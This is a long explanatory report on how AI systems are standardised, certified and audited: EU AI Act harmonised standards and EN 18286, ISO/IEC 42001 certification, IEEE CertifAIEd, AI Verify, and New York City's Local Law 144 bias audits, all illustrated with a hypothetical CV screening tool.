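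If suitable standards do not arrive, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. Companies that follow them get the same presumption. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power. It preferred to support JTC 21, might publish guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. This reluctance probably made the power less useful for putting pressure on the committee.

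### Two missed deadlines and a postponed law

The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act appeared in the Official Journal. It set a deadline of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but JTC 21 missed that deadline too.

About a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and criticised their structure and scope, the level of detail in their technical requirements, and how they fitted together.

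CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures that the two organisations' technical boards agreed in October 2025. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of its already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. JTC 21 would then address any enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing as soon as the standard was published. CEN and CENELEC called these measures exceptional and temporary, and aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

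Skipping the vote saves time but makes the enquiry less useful. If an equality body pointed out that a draft's test for bias overlooks disabled applicants, companies could gain the presumption of conformity by following the uncorrected version, because the correction would not appear until the next one. The Commission could refuse to cite the faulty version, but it would then be responsible for further delay.

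EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first standard to be ready. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the standard, records a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so EN 18286 apparently did not use the shortcut. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July, and the CEN entry dates its publication to 4 August.

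EN 18286 gained legal weight only on 14 October 2026, when it became applicable as a harmonised standard after the Official Journal published the Commission's Implementing Decision 2026/2274. European Parliament Research's statement that the standard was "published in October 2026" seems to refer to its citation in the Official Journal.

By then the EU had postponed the rules that the standards were meant to support. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. European Parliament Research says that the Parliament and the Council adopted it on 29 May, which cannot be right if the Parliament's final vote was in June.

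The rules for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The EU published the regulation that changed these dates only nine days before the rules for hiring tools would have taken effect. Its recitals attribute the change to both the late standards and slow preparations in the member states, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

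A committee's delay in writing voluntary standards therefore helped to postpone a binding law by 16 months. Companies reasonably complained that without the standards they would have to interpret vague requirements on their own, which would be hardest for small companies. But the Act did not strictly depend on the standards. CEN's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 notes that the essential requirements are written to support conformity assessment even without harmonised standards. Legislators could have kept the original date and accepted more legal uncertainty for companies. They chose to postpone it, so applicants have to wait longer for the Act's protection.

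### What EN 18286 requires

Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a documented quality management system. The standard's task is to turn this into procedures, and adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post about the draft, lists what it must cover. The screening company would need:

- a strategy for complying with the Act, including how it handles changes to the tool
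- procedures for designing the tool and for testing it before, during and after development, with a stated frequency for the tests
- procedures for data, from collection and labelling to storage and retention
- risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents
- arrangements for communicating with authorities, employers and suppliers of data
- records, and a description of who is responsible for what
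- enough resources, including a secure supply of what the tool depends on, for instance in case another firm withdraws the language model behind it

Much of this would be familiar to a company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001, and an annex to the October 2025 draft matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. However, the Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. It found "foundational differences" in what the two systems mean by risk and in what they are for.

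The draft of EN 18286 defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, whereas ordinary quality management also includes what customers expect. A screening tool that satisfies every employer that buys it could still be of poor quality in this sense. The draft also counts interference with a person's fundamental rights as a harm, so the company has to include unfair rejections when it assesses risk. In judging their severity, the company considers how many people are affected, whether the harm can be undone, and whether those at risk are under 18 or otherwise especially vulnerable.

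Companies also have less freedom to choose their own measures and set the boundaries of their management systems. As adamleonsmith explains, a harmonised standard, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, may not let the provider select from a list of controls. In setting the boundaries, the draft requires companies to consider the legal requirements and the intended purpose of each AI system, which would make it hard to exclude the department that buys hiring data.

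The draft is less demanding about participation. Its procedures for consulting affected people about fundamental rights are in an annex labelled "informative", so they are only guidance. Elsewhere, the draft says only that checks on whether the company has controlled risks to these rights "can include" consultation, testing in real conditions and review by independent experts.

EN 18286 covers the provider's procedures under Article 17 of the AI Act. The requirements for the AI system itself are elsewhere in the Act, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it says that "this standard changes everything". A provider can currently follow a cited standard for managing its tests, but none specifies which results are good enough.

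Even for Article 17, the legal position may be less clear than the announcement suggests. A recital in the European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, not Article 17. Before the Commission cited the standard, adamleonsmith wrote that it would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17. A company that intends to rely on the presumption should check the exact wording of the Commission's decision and of the amended Act.

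### The standards still to come

The Commission requested standards in ten areas. The standard for quality management is finished. European Parliament Research reported in late October 2026 that those for the other nine areas were still in development. The table lists these nine, with questions that a standard might settle for the screening tool.

| Area | Article of the Act | Possible question for the screening tool |
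|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | How should the company weigh 15 lost interviews against faster screening? |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | How many disabled applicants do the test data need? |
| Logging | 12 | What must the tool record about each score? |
| Transparency | 13 | Which known weaknesses must the company tell employers about? |
| Human oversight | 14 | What does a recruiter need in order to overrule a score? |
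| Accuracy | 15 | Which errors count, and how many are too many? |
| Robustness | 15 | How much may a score change if only the CV's layout changes? |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Which tricks with hidden text must the tool withstand? |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | What evidence must an assessor examine? |

These gaps also affect EN 18286. Its October 2025 draft takes its definitions of risk, harm and fundamental rights from prEN 18228, the risk management standard, which was then only a working draft.

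The schedule is tight but possible. The Commission cited EN 18286, the quality management standard, about four months after its formal vote closed. If JTC 21 finishes the other standards by the end of 2026 and the Commission reviews them at the same speed, it could cite them around the end of April 2027. Companies would then have seven months to adapt before the rules for hiring tools apply. However, the Commission would have to review several standards at once, and some will probably be more contentious than EN 18286.

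The Commission will assess standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible and show objectively whether a product complies. The checklist also calls for requirements on the product's design and properties rather than the maker's competence or resources. This suits a standard on accuracy much better than one on quality management, which has to deal with the maker. If the Commission applies the checklist strictly, the remaining standards may have to be more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about what to measure and perhaps what result is acceptable.

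### Why general-purpose models have a code of practice

If the screening company builds its tool on another firm's general-purpose model, the developer of that model has separate duties under the Act. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for them. It instead directs developers to the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it has endorsed.

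Time seems to be the main reason for using a code instead of a standard. The first standard for high-risk systems reached the Official Journal three years and five months after the Commission's request, far too late for duties that began a year after the Act entered into force. Experts wrote the code in less than a year, without needing agreement among national standards bodies. It may also be too early for a standard on the most powerful models, because developers and regulators are still working out how to test them.

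The code's commitments leave a lot to interpretation. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) deals entirely with Commitment 8, which concerns who at a company manages systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The company must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It might give these responsibilities to a board committee, the managers in charge of a model, a chief risk officer and an internal auditor. It must also give them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The report analyses what the wording means and adds a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities.

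Developers who sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, but they don't get a presumption of conformity. The Act would allow that presumption for general-purpose models if the Commission requested a harmonised standard and later cited it.

The code offers little direct help to job applicants. It applies to the model's developer, who may never have considered its use in hiring. Even if the developer follows every commitment, the model could still mark applicants down for career breaks. The screening company remains responsible for testing for this.

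### The dispute over who writes the standards

Standards committees have long made technical decisions for EU product law, such as how to test whether a machine is safe. A committee on AI may also have to decide what counts as fair, for instance by choosing between equal selection rates and equal error rates as the measure for suppliers across Europe. In *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the European Ombudswoman pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) had already acknowledged that including these rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge".

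The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates corporate lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, make consultants disclose their clients, and improve the balance of interests.

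The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission holds no official statistics on whom the members represent. A headcount also doesn't measure how much of the text each group writes. A company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years, whereas an academic may have to fit the work around a full-time job. But while the members' affiliations are secret, outsiders cannot verify the complaint that industry dominates either.

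Organisations that represent the public have a real part in the work. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and has contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. Equinet, a network of public equality bodies, also takes part and would be a natural advocate for rejected applicants.

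These organisations have limited influence because they can comment and try to persuade, but only national standards bodies vote. They also have little money for the amount of work. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for work on standards of every kind, not only AI. The Commission's evaluation found that such groups struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

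Defenders of the system also point to the Commission's supervision. Seven of its officials have registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explain the law but do not vote or write the standards, and the Commission reviews each standard before citing it. This should catch a standard that falls short of the Act. It is less useful for choices the Act leaves open, because the Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that satisfies the legal requirements. If two fairness measures were both compatible with the Act, the committee's choice between them would stand.

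The EU's Court of Justice has moved harmonised standards closer to ordinary law. In 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*, it treated them as part of EU law and emphasised the Commission's duty to monitor how standards organisations develop them. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, brought a case after asking the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. On 5 March 2024, the court held that the rule of law requires free access to the law, and that this public interest justified disclosing the requested standards.

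People often still have to buy standards, and EN 18286 is for sale in the online catalogue. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that have become part of EU law. By its own reasoning, that should include EN 18286 since October 2026. But requesting a copy is less convenient than downloading one for free, and a rejected applicant may not know they have the right to request it.

The Commission also reads the ruling narrowly. It argues that a draft has no legal effect before it is cited, so the public does not have the same right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This reading may be correct, but it means that people get free access only once the text is settled. Before that, they can comment during the public enquiry if they know about it and can get the draft from their national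 body. One reader of adamleonsmith's post asked whether people outside CEN's process could find the draft anywhere.

In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, announced that she wanted the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent, though she cannot force it to do so (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had earlier rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to disclosing them, since JTC 21 could publish each expert's employer and each consultant's clients without excluding anyone. The Commission also worries that greater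 openness would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC, but they sell the text of standards, and publishing a list of who helped to write it would be unlikely to reduce sales.

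## Certification: how an audit becomes a certificate

Any company can claim to follow ISO/IEC 42001, whether or not it does. A certification body audits the company once on behalf of all its customers. This saves much repeated checking, but customers then depend on auditors they did not choose and whose report they will probably never read.

### From application to renewal

Suppose the company that makes the screening tool has 60 employees and applies for a certificate. Its application describes the scope, meaning the activities, sites and AI systems the certificate should cover. The certification body makes sure it has auditors who understand hiring software, then works out how much time they need.

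The certification body normally bases the length of an audit on the number of people whose work falls within the scope, then adjusts for complexity. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, sets binding rules for this calculation. In an invented example, a company with 60 people in scope might need eight auditor-days. The body might add two because the company's AI tool affects people's livelihoods and depends on another firm's language model, and subtract one because the company already has a certificate for information security. Two auditors would then share nine auditor-days of work. For older standards, a yearly check takes about a third as long as the first audit and a renewal about two thirds. At those rates, this company's yearly check would take three auditor-days and its renewal six.

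The procedure comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to the certification of all management systems. It divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's AI policy, its risk and impact assessments, and its statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen. They also check that the company has started to audit itself. If the documents describe a test that nobody has carried out yet, the auditors can point this out, and the company can postpone stage 2 until it is ready.

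In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe, usually by visiting it. They cannot examine everything, so they take samples. They might interview the head of AI risk, watch an engineer run the paired CV test and follow a few releases from the first test to the final approval.

Samples can easily miss a fault. Suppose the company released 40 versions of the tool last year and skipped the paired test for two of them. If the auditors pick five versions at random, their chance of missing both is 35/40 × 34/39, or 76%. Picking 20 versions would reduce the chance to 24% but take about four times as long. When the company keeps its test results in a database, the auditors can do better by asking for a list of every version without a result, which takes minutes.

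Auditors call a nonconformity major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, and minor otherwise. One untested version would probably be a minor nonconformity. If the head of AI risk turned out to have no power to hold a release, that would be a major one, because the company's protection against faulty versions depends on that power.

The auditors can only recommend a certificate; someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant it. Before that decision, the company must have corrected every major nonconformity and the body must have verified the corrections. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. If the body cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, the auditors must repeat that stage.

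The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers complaints, internal audits, earlier nonconformities and changes in the company's work. The first must take place within twelve months of the certification decision. Before the certificate expires, a renewal audit reviews how the management system has performed over the whole period. The certification body can also suspend or withdraw the certificate, or reduce its scope. A company that updates its tool every week will release about 50 versions between annual visits, so for most of the year its customers depend on the company's own controls.

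### Who checks the certification body

In most countries, nothing prevents a consultant who knows little about AI from selling ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Customers can protect themselves by insisting on a certificate from an accredited certification body. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and ANAB in the United States, examine a certification body's procedures and staff, and watch its auditors at work. BSI, a British certification body, added ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to those it held from UKAS and the Dutch body RvA. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another under an international agreement.

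ISO/IEC 42006 is the standard that accreditation bodies can use for AI. It appeared in July 2025, a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, and adds to the general requirements in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Auditors need an education equivalent to university level, four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. They also need at least 24 hours of training, and either ten days of auditing or three complete audits in the past five years.

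One year of experience with AI is not much for someone who may have to judge whether a test of a language model is any good. The standard compensates partly by setting requirements for the whole team. Together, its members must know all the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 and understand bias, data quality and impact assessment. When there are signs of serious harm to people, they must also be able to trace them to the responsible part of the management system. At the screening company, they might start with a complaint from a rejected applicant with a career break and work out which procedure should have prevented the penalty for the break.

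An audit team leader should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027, two years after the year the requirements were published, three information security audits are enough. Until then, someone who has never audited an AI management system may lead the audit of a hiring-tool company. This is probably unavoidable, because auditors cannot gain experience before audits take place. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for language-model applications, dates the start of accredited certification against ISO/IEC 42001 to 2024 and 2025.

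Customers can look up many accredited certificates in an online database called IAF CertSearch. Johnston (2025), who runs the company behind the database, reports in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* that more than 65,000 users had created accounts. Mandatory Document 28, in force since October 2024, directs certification bodies to use the database, but not every country enforces it. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, says in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it does not object when German certification bodies stay out, and warns that voluntary publication there may even be inadmissible under accreditation law. A German supplier's certificate may therefore be genuine even if it is missing from the database, and an employer can check by asking the certification body directly.

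### What a certificate covers

In April 2026, the certification body LL-C (2026) issued a certificate to Auditdata, a company in Copenhagen. It covers the use of AI to support the development, operation and improvement of the company's products, in its consulting services and in its internal processes. The auditors finished their visit on 2 April and LL-C made its decision a week later. The first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027, and the certificate expires on 8 April 2029.

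The certificate refers to version 02 of the company's statement of applicability but does not reproduce it, so a customer who wants to know which controls Auditdata has chosen must ask for that document. The certificate's scope describes a company that uses AI in its work, and a customer would also have to ask whether the scope covers an AI feature in one of its products.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has a certificate with a narrower and clearer scope. Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* lists the four services covered by the November 2024 certification as Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. The screening company might use Textract to read scanned CVs and a language model on Bedrock to score them. The certification covered AWS's management of both services, but not the screening company's scoring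 instructions or the work of any outside developer that trained the model. It also did not cover Rekognition, Amazon's software for analysing faces.

AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, meaning that the auditors recorded no failure to meet the standard in what they examined. The four services could still have had faults.

A certification body that issues an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate asserts that the organisation's management system, within the stated scope, met the standard's requirements when auditors examined a sample of the evidence. It does not assert that any particular AI system is safe, lawful or fair. Dhiman points out that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law.

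To prevent misunderstanding, ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Auditdata's certificate includes this statement. Advertising is harder to control. In June 2026, the hiring-services company G-P (2026) announced its certificate under a headline that included "Setting the Global Standard for Trust and Ethical AI in Global Employment". The press release linked the certificate to the company's commitment to "secure, compliant, and responsible" hiring software. An employer could easily conclude that auditors had found G-P's software fair or lawful, but an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not establish either.

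### How many organisations have one

ISO's annual survey of certificates first included ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition, according to *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement from Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies. The survey found more than 3.28 million valid accredited certificates at the end of 2025 across all the standards it covered.

Three older standards, ISO 9001 (quality), ISO 14001 (environmental management) and ISO 45001 (safety at work), account for about 2.95 million of these, which leaves about 330,000 for all the others. According to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024*, thirteen other standards already had about 271,000 certificates a year earlier, including 96,709 for information security. If their total did not fall, ISO/IEC 42001 had at most 60,000 or 70,000 certificates, and probably far fewer, because some of the thirteen will have gained certificates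 since.

The number of ISO 9001 certificates rose by 76% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, from 837,978 to 1,474,118. It seems unlikely that so many companies adopted a decades-old standard in a single year, so the new rule on uploading certificates, which took effect in October 2024, probably explains much of the increase. A rapid rise in AI certificates over the next few years could also come partly from better counting.

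### Assessing the system instead of the organisation

An employer that wants evidence about the screening tool itself needs a different kind of assessment, such as IEEE's CertifAIEd programme, which evaluates individual AI systems against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor first profiles the system to decide which criteria matter for its use and how demanding they should be. The developer then supplies evidence for each relevant criterion, the assessor judges it, and a separate certifier decides whether the system may carry the programme's mark.

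For the screening tool, the criteria on bias would probably matter most. An assessor could ask which groups the tool might disadvantage, how the company tested for this and what it did about the results. These questions address applicants' concerns much more directly than an audit of the company's management would. But many of the criteria concern what the developer did and recorded, so the mark does not guarantee a particular impact ratio. The mark also applies only to the system the assessor saw, and a new language model could make the assessment out of date within weeks.

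Singapore's government took another approach with AI Verify, which it launched in 2022 and later released as free, open-source software. A company runs technical tests of its model's fairness, robustness and explainability, and answers questions about its procedures, supporting its answers with documents. The software then produces a report that the company can show to customers. AI Verify's original tests suit conventional models that sort cases or predict numbers, so they would work on a simple CV scorer. A separate set of tools, Project Moonshot, covers applications built on language models.

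AI Verify does not set a pass mark, and its developers do not promise that a system tested with it is free from bias. Its report can still be more useful than a certificate to an employer that understands it, because it gives test results, such as the true positive rate for each group. Other employers may notice only the government's name on it. Companies also usually run the tests themselves, on data they have chosen. In 2025, Singapore partly addressed this problem with a pilot that paired organisations using generative AI with specialist outside testers.

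| Route | What it assesses | Who normally assesses it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | Certification body | Certificate for three years |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | A system's ethical properties | Assessor and certifier under IEEE's programme | Certificate and mark |
| AI Verify | A model's test results and the procedures around it | The company, sometimes with an outside tester | Report without a pass mark |
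| EU AI Act | A high-risk system and its provider's quality management | For hiring tools, the provider | Declaration of conformity and CE marking |

Companies can combine these routes. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a scheme that certifies AI products to take an existing management-system certificate into account, so nobody has to examine the same procedures twice. The product assessors could then focus on the screening tool's scores.

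### Why the provider assesses its own hiring tool

Of the four routes, only the AI Act's assessment will be compulsory for the screening tool, starting in December 2027. But under Article 43, the company carries out this assessment itself. The same applies to nearly all the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as education and credit scoring.

The company must verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examine the tool's technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and check that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the product and registers the tool in an EU database. No outsider has to approve any of this before the company sells the tool. An employer may recognise the CE marking from toys and kettles, and assume wrongly that an independent laboratory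 has tested the software. (For many kettles, too, the manufacturer makes the declaration.)

The Act's recitals explain that legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers had experience with product safety, but these systems pose different kinds of risk. A practical argument for the limit is that a shortage of competent assessors could have kept good tools off the market while doing little to stop bad ones. The drawback is that a company with a product to sell chooses the tests and judges the results.

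Providers need a notified body mainly in two situations. For biometric systems on the Annex III list, such as those that recognise people at a distance, the provider may assess its own system only if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Most of those standards do not exist yet, so a provider that had to comply today would need a notified body. For AI in products such as medical devices, the assessment follows the existing law for that product, which often already requires one.

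Adding biometrics to a hiring tool does not always lead to an assessment by a notified body, because some biometric features are banned. For example, the screening company could not lawfully add a feature that inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews. The Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines include recruitment in the ban.

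National authorities can check ordinary hiring tools later. They can demand the documentation and test results, order the company to correct or withdraw the tool, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). How well this works will depend on how often the authorities check. The Commission can also extend assessment by notified bodies to hiring tools without a new law, and would have good reason to if the authorities found that companies' own assessments were often wrong.

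### Payment, scope and access

A certification body is paid by the companies it audits, and a company that expects a strict auditor can choose another. ISO/IEC 42006 addresses some obvious conflicts of interest. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management systems. It also may not recommend specific solutions, carry out a client's internal audits (even under another name such as "inspection"), or outsource the certification work. These rules stop certification bodies from auditing their own work, but don't remove their financial dependence on clients.

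Good experimental evidence indicates that changing who pays the auditor makes a difference. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues studied pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and their plants then reduced pollution.

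The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from payment alone. Pollution is easier to measure again than the quality of an impact assessment, but a second auditor could repeat the paired CV test. Accreditation bodies could apply the same idea to AI by collecting fees in a common fund, paying auditors from it and assigning them to companies. Companies would probably object to losing their choice of auditor, and certification bodies to losing their clients.

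The client also chooses the scope, and may leave out an awkward department such as the one that buys hiring data. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires that the scope on a certificate not be misleading, so a good auditor would question this exclusion. The most effective remedy is for an employer buying the screening tool to require in its contract that the scope name the tool and include data purchasing, testing and release approval. The employer can also ask for the statement of applicability. If large employers did this regularly, a certificate with a narrow scope would be worth little to the client.

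Access is more difficult, because a company may have legitimate secrets. Before the audit, a certification body must ask the client which information it will withhold as confidential, which may include source code and raw data. If the body concludes that it cannot audit adequately without that information, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. The two must also agree on safeguards for sensitive material. For example, the screening company might let auditors read its test code on its premises without taking a copy.

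This rule is sensible, but the certification body decides what is adequate and loses a fee if it decides against the client. An accreditation body can review the decision afterwards, but a customer usually learns nothing about it. A short public summary of what the auditors asked for and did not receive would help, and need not reveal any secrets.

### Evidence that certificates change anything

Certificates for quality and environmental management have existed long enough for researchers to compare companies with and without them. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel examined a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. Matching cannot rule out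 that well-run companies are more likely to seek a certificate.

Pollution is perhaps a better comparison for AI, because people outside the company suffer the harm. *Covenants with Weak Swords*, a 2005 study by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, examined more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Facilities with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than others did, even after the study accounted for past emissions and tried to correct for the kind of facility that seeks certification. This is encouraging because ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for management but doesn't limit the harm itself. But those facilities also faced regulators and legal limits. Nobody routinely measures how hiring tools treat applicants, so an AI certificate may have less effect.

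The evidence for AI certificates is much weaker. *LAAF* describes the evidence on adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 as thin. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations implemented the standard. One dates from 2024, so it can have covered about a year of use at most. These gains are also benefits to the organisations, and a company's reputation can improve while its tool continues to reject people unfairly. No studies of AI certificates yet seem comparable to the studies of emissions.

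Researchers know more about how people respond to AI labels. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people in 2023 and surveyed a representative sample of 302. A label made respondents significantly more willing to trust and use AI in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations, and the effect was stronger when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought labels could ease their worries about data protection, but were less confident that labels could address worries about a system's performance.

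The survey measured what people said about AI systems described to them, and they might behave differently when using one. If the effect is real, inaccurate labels are dangerous, because people would trust an unfair tool more in the situations where it could hurt them most. That is a good reason to keep management-system certificates off products. An applicant who saw an ISO/IEC 42001 logo beside the "submit" button could reasonably think someone had checked whether the tool was fair.

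Researchers could test without much difficulty whether certification improves hiring tools. They could send the same pairs of CVs through several companies' tools before and after the companies obtained certificates, and compare the changes in results with those at companies that had not applied. They would need the cooperation of a few employers that use the tools, but not the source code or the auditors' reports.

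## A compulsory audit in practice: New York City's hiring law

Certification is voluntary, but New York City bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing this rule, Local Law 144, on 5 July 2023, and was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial software. Researchers have since examined the published audits, the auditors' work and the city's enforcement, so there is better evidence about this law than about any AI certificate.

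### What employers must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies, not to the companies that make the tools. It covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening candidates. *The Rules of the City of New York* limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person.

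An employer whose tool fits this definition has three duties:

- **Audit:** have an independent auditor test the tool no more than a year before using it.
- **Publication:** post a summary of the latest results on its website.
- **Notice:** tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool will assess.

Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

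### What the auditor calculates

If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median. The auditor then calculates the impact ratios from these rates.

The law does not require tests for age, disability or pregnancy. A penalty for career breaks would show up in the audit only if it lowered the ratio for women or another listed group. The auditor also does not have to check whether people with high scores do the job better, so a tool that scored a large number of applicants at random would do very well. One commenter in *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit "equates bias with score or categorization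 differences by group".

The law sets no minimum impact ratio either. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers need not take any specific action because of a bad result. If the screening tool had an impact ratio of 0.69, as in the earlier example, the employer could publish the figure and keep using the tool, although doing so might still break anti-discrimination law.

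### Employers decide whether the law covers them

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes how 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. The employers were a random sample, drawn mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates. The students searched as a determined job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

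The researchers could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have paid for an audit and kept the results secret, or posted them where the students did not look. The students might also have found no notice because employers may send notices by post or email. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

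The problem arises because whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight the employer gives its score, and outsiders cannot see that weight. Two employers could use the same screening tool and only one would need an audit. When the researchers wrote to employers to check their results, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this narrow definition partly to lobbying. The study draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law, conducted between July and December 2023. Those who knew how the city had drafted the law said that AI vendors and large employers had pressed for a weaker definition. In public comments, civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition, while companies wanted to keep it. The phrase had been in the law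 since 2021, but the city did not define it narrowly until April 2023. In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, a lawyer recalls that several clients then put their audits aside because they thought people were sufficiently involved in their decisions.

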